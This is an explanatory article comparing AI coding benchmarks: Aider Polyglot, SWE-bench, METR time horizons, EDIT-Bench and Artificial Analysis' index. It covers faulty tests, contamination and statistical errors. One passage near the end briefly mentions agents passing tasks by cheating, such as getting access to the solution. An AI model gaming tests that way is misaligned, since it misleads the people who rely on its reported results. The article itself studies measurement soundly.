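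Terminal-Bench, from the Laude Institute, tests AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. An agent can run a program, look at the result and change its approach, whereas a model in Aider's harness sees the error output only once.

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main figure for each model is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

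### Seven OpenAI models on two tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published scores on Aider Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified for seven of its models. OpenAI left out 23 SWE-bench problems that it couldn't run reliably.

| Model | Aider Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| o4-mini | 58.2% | 68.1% |
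| GPT-4.1 | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.6% | 23.6% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.98. The models also come from one company and range from very small to very large, so their scores on almost any two coding tests would correlate somewhat.

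o4-mini fits the pattern worst. It trails o3 by 21 points on Aider but by only one on SWE-bench. This is the model that scored 72.0% in Aider's own run, and that higher figure fits its SWE-bench result much better. OpenAI's 58.2% may therefore be the odd one out.

The tests differ more in the pace of progress they show. GPT-4.1 failed 47% of Aider's exercises and 45% of the SWE-bench problems. GPT-5's failure rate was lower by a factor of 3.9 on Aider but only 1.8 on SWE-bench. One explanation is that models improved faster at small exercises than at work on real projects. Another is that many of the remaining SWE-bench problems were faulty, as OpenAI later found.

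### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions.

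To check the tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the original programmer fixed, but the tests check all three.

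Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, failures on the sound problems fell from about 29% of the benchmark with GPT-4.1 to about 9% with GPT-5, a factor of 3.3, close to Aider's 3.9. Models do solve some of the faulty problems, so the true factor is lower, but the faults could explain much of the gap between the two trends.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and some of these solutions appear to come from memory. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description never clearly specifies. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

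OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Solving every sound task would give a model only about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Others require a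 detail that the task doesn't give, which the model may have guessed or remembered.

Aider's exercises are less prone to the `get_annotation` kind of fault, because the starter file includes the names of the functions that the tests call. But OpenAI's two audits didn't cover Aider's exercises, so the exercises may have other kinds of faults.

### A scale in hours

Time horizons and Aider Polyglot scores have moved differently since o1. Epoch AI's page on o1 gives it a time horizon of 38 minutes 50 seconds and the best model 17 hours 25 minutes, about 27 times as long. On Aider Polyglot, the page lists 62% for o1 and 88% for GPT-5, which still has the best score.

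Aider scores and METR's time horizons both improved rapidly until August 2025. METR puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, 3.5 times o1's, which means a doubling roughly every four months. METR has added tasks since it first tested GPT-5, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Over the same period, the failure rate on Aider halved about every four and a half months. The two rates measure different things, and their closeness is partly luck.

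Even if Aider had kept testing frontier models after that, a percentage would have had trouble registering their progress. METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that every exercise in a 225-exercise test took a person 30 minutes and that *k* were 1. Both numbers are invented, but any others would produce the same pattern.

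| Time horizon | Predicted pass rate | Exercises solved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 113 | |
| 1 hour | 67% | 150 | 37 |
| 2 hours | 80% | 180 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 89% | 200 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 94% | 212 | 12 |
| 16 hours | 97% | 218 | 6 |

The model improves by the same factor with each doubling, but the gain shrinks from 37 exercises to six, and the last gain would be hard to distinguish from chance.

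Measuring in hours also has a limit, because METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged set (METR, 2026), 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, which applies to the 17 hours 25 minutes on Epoch's page.

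METR can add longer tasks and still report in hours, whereas if Gauthier added harder exercises to Aider Polyglot, it would change what a score of 88% means. METR published such an extension on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that, with the longer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A work week of 40 hours would be about 60 times o1's horizon.

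The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. METR estimated most of the human times in the new set instead of measuring them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

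Equal multiples also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. o1's time horizon was already past 30 minutes, so comparing it with GPT-5 is more reliable than comparing older models with each other.

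METR's original tasks, like Aider's, have clear instructions and automatic grading. The November update added some tasks that people have to judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

### Vague requests from working programmers

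EDIT-Bench resembles Aider Polyglot more closely than the other tests do, because in both, a model edits existing code on instruction. But EDIT-Bench takes its instructions from programmers at work. To collect them, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that gave programmers free access to AI models. They recorded what 458 users asked for, along with the code on screen and the part each user had highlighted.

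The problems come from 2,672 edits that users accepted. Trivial and near-duplicate requests were removed, as were those in programming languages other than Python and JavaScript. Five programmers then managed to write tests for 109 of the rest, and translation into other natural languages brought the total to 540 problems. The requests average 238 characters, compared with 606 in Aider Polyglot, and some are as vague as "fix this". A model gets one attempt and writes out the whole file, so it can't lose points for a badly formed diff.

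Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the 40 models Chi and colleagues tested, passing 64.8%. In their test, GPT-5 at its default medium effort did worse than the smaller GPT-5 mini, but on Aider, GPT-5 scored 86.7% at medium effort and GPT-5 mini 71.6% at high effort. GPT-5's failures in Chi and colleagues' test included simple errors, such as in indentation, and missed edge cases.

Across the 17 models with scores on both tests, they report a correlation of 0.24 with a p-value of 0.06. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two tests were in fact unrelated. The printed value is wrong for 17 models. The usual test statistic is

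*t* = 0.24 × √15 / √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 0.96,

which gives a p-value of about 0.35. A correlation of 0.24 would need around 62 models to reach 0.06. The paper's p-value for Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, has the same problem. It should be about 0.56 for a correlation of 0.11 over 30 models, and the paper prints 0.01. The value for SWE-bench, 0.2 for a correlation of 0.32, is right.

With the corrected figures, the 95% interval for the correlation between EDIT-Bench and Aider runs from −0.27 to 0.65, so the two tests could be unrelated or could agree fairly well. Noise in the scores also pulls the correlation towards zero, and EDIT-Bench is noisier than a test with 540 independent problems because most of its 540 are translations of the same 109. Chi and colleagues conclude that their test captures difficulties that Aider's exercises lack. GPT-5's poor result is some evidence for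 this, but the correlation adds little support.

### Could the models have known the answers?

Aider's exercises and many of their solutions were public long before the benchmark existed. Exercism keeps its exercises in open repositories with example solutions, and learners can publish their own solutions. Aider's selection of 225 exercises has been public since December 2024. Models train on large amounts of public code, so the training data for most of them probably includes some of this material.

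When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, it found rarer and milder signs of contamination for Pro. Neither result measures how much of Aider's exercises models have memorized. A tester could adapt the method by giving a model the name of an exercise and asking for the test file, which the harness never shows the model.

However, memorization alone does not explain the rise in scores well. Solutions were already online in 2024, when most of Gauthier's seven models failed these exercises. Newer models would need to have been trained on more copies of the solutions or to have memorized them better. Both are possible, since developers collected some of the newer models' training data after the benchmark came out.

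First-attempt scores are stronger evidence against memorization. A model that could recite a working solution would pass on its first try, but GPT-5 failed almost half of the exercises on its first try. Its first-try score also rose with more reasoning time, which suggests that it was working the answers out. It could still have partly memorized a useful trick or an edge case that the tests check.

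Other defenses of the benchmark are weaker. Using six languages makes memorising harder, but Exercism has solutions in all six. Strict edit formats stop a model from simply pasting in a remembered file, but developers can train for the format, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Agreement with SWE-bench Verified is also weak evidence, because models had seen some of those answers too. METR's results are stronger evidence, because METR keeps some of its tasks private and GPT-5 still had a much longer time horizon than o1.

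Memorisation has therefore probably raised some scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 26-point rise. Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, so short exercises with unit tests are ideal for it. A model could improve greatly at such exercises without having seen any of the benchmark's 225, and improve less at vague requests or large projects.

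### What testers compare now

Newer comparisons rely on longer tasks and on agents that can run their own code. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement for developers led with SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot. The headline tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines three equally weighted benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index, which reached version 2.1 by November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists the three, and Aider Polyglot is not among them.

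| Component | Kind of task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Software engineering | 132 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Work in a terminal | 66 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Technical questions | 124 |

Each agent attempts every task three times, and its score is the average. Artificial Analysis also publishes the cost and running time per task, and gives no credit when an agent passes by cheating, such as by getting access to the solution. These tests are harder for the best models than Aider is, but they have fewer tasks. At a score of 80%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about five points on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and under three on Aider. Averaging three attempts reduces the random variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce this error.

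An index can also put tests of different difficulty on one scale. Item-response theory, a statistical method that Fithian applied to METR's data, jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. It can then compare a model run only on hard tests with one run only on easy tests, if enough other models were run on both. Aider's scores would still help place weaker models on such a scale, but they could add nothing about frontier models that Aider never ran.

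The Epoch Capabilities Index is Epoch AI's overall score for each model, and it isn't capped at 100. o1 scores 141 and the best model scores 173. o1 ranked first of 86 models when it came out and now shares 124th place among 248. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including these two, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.
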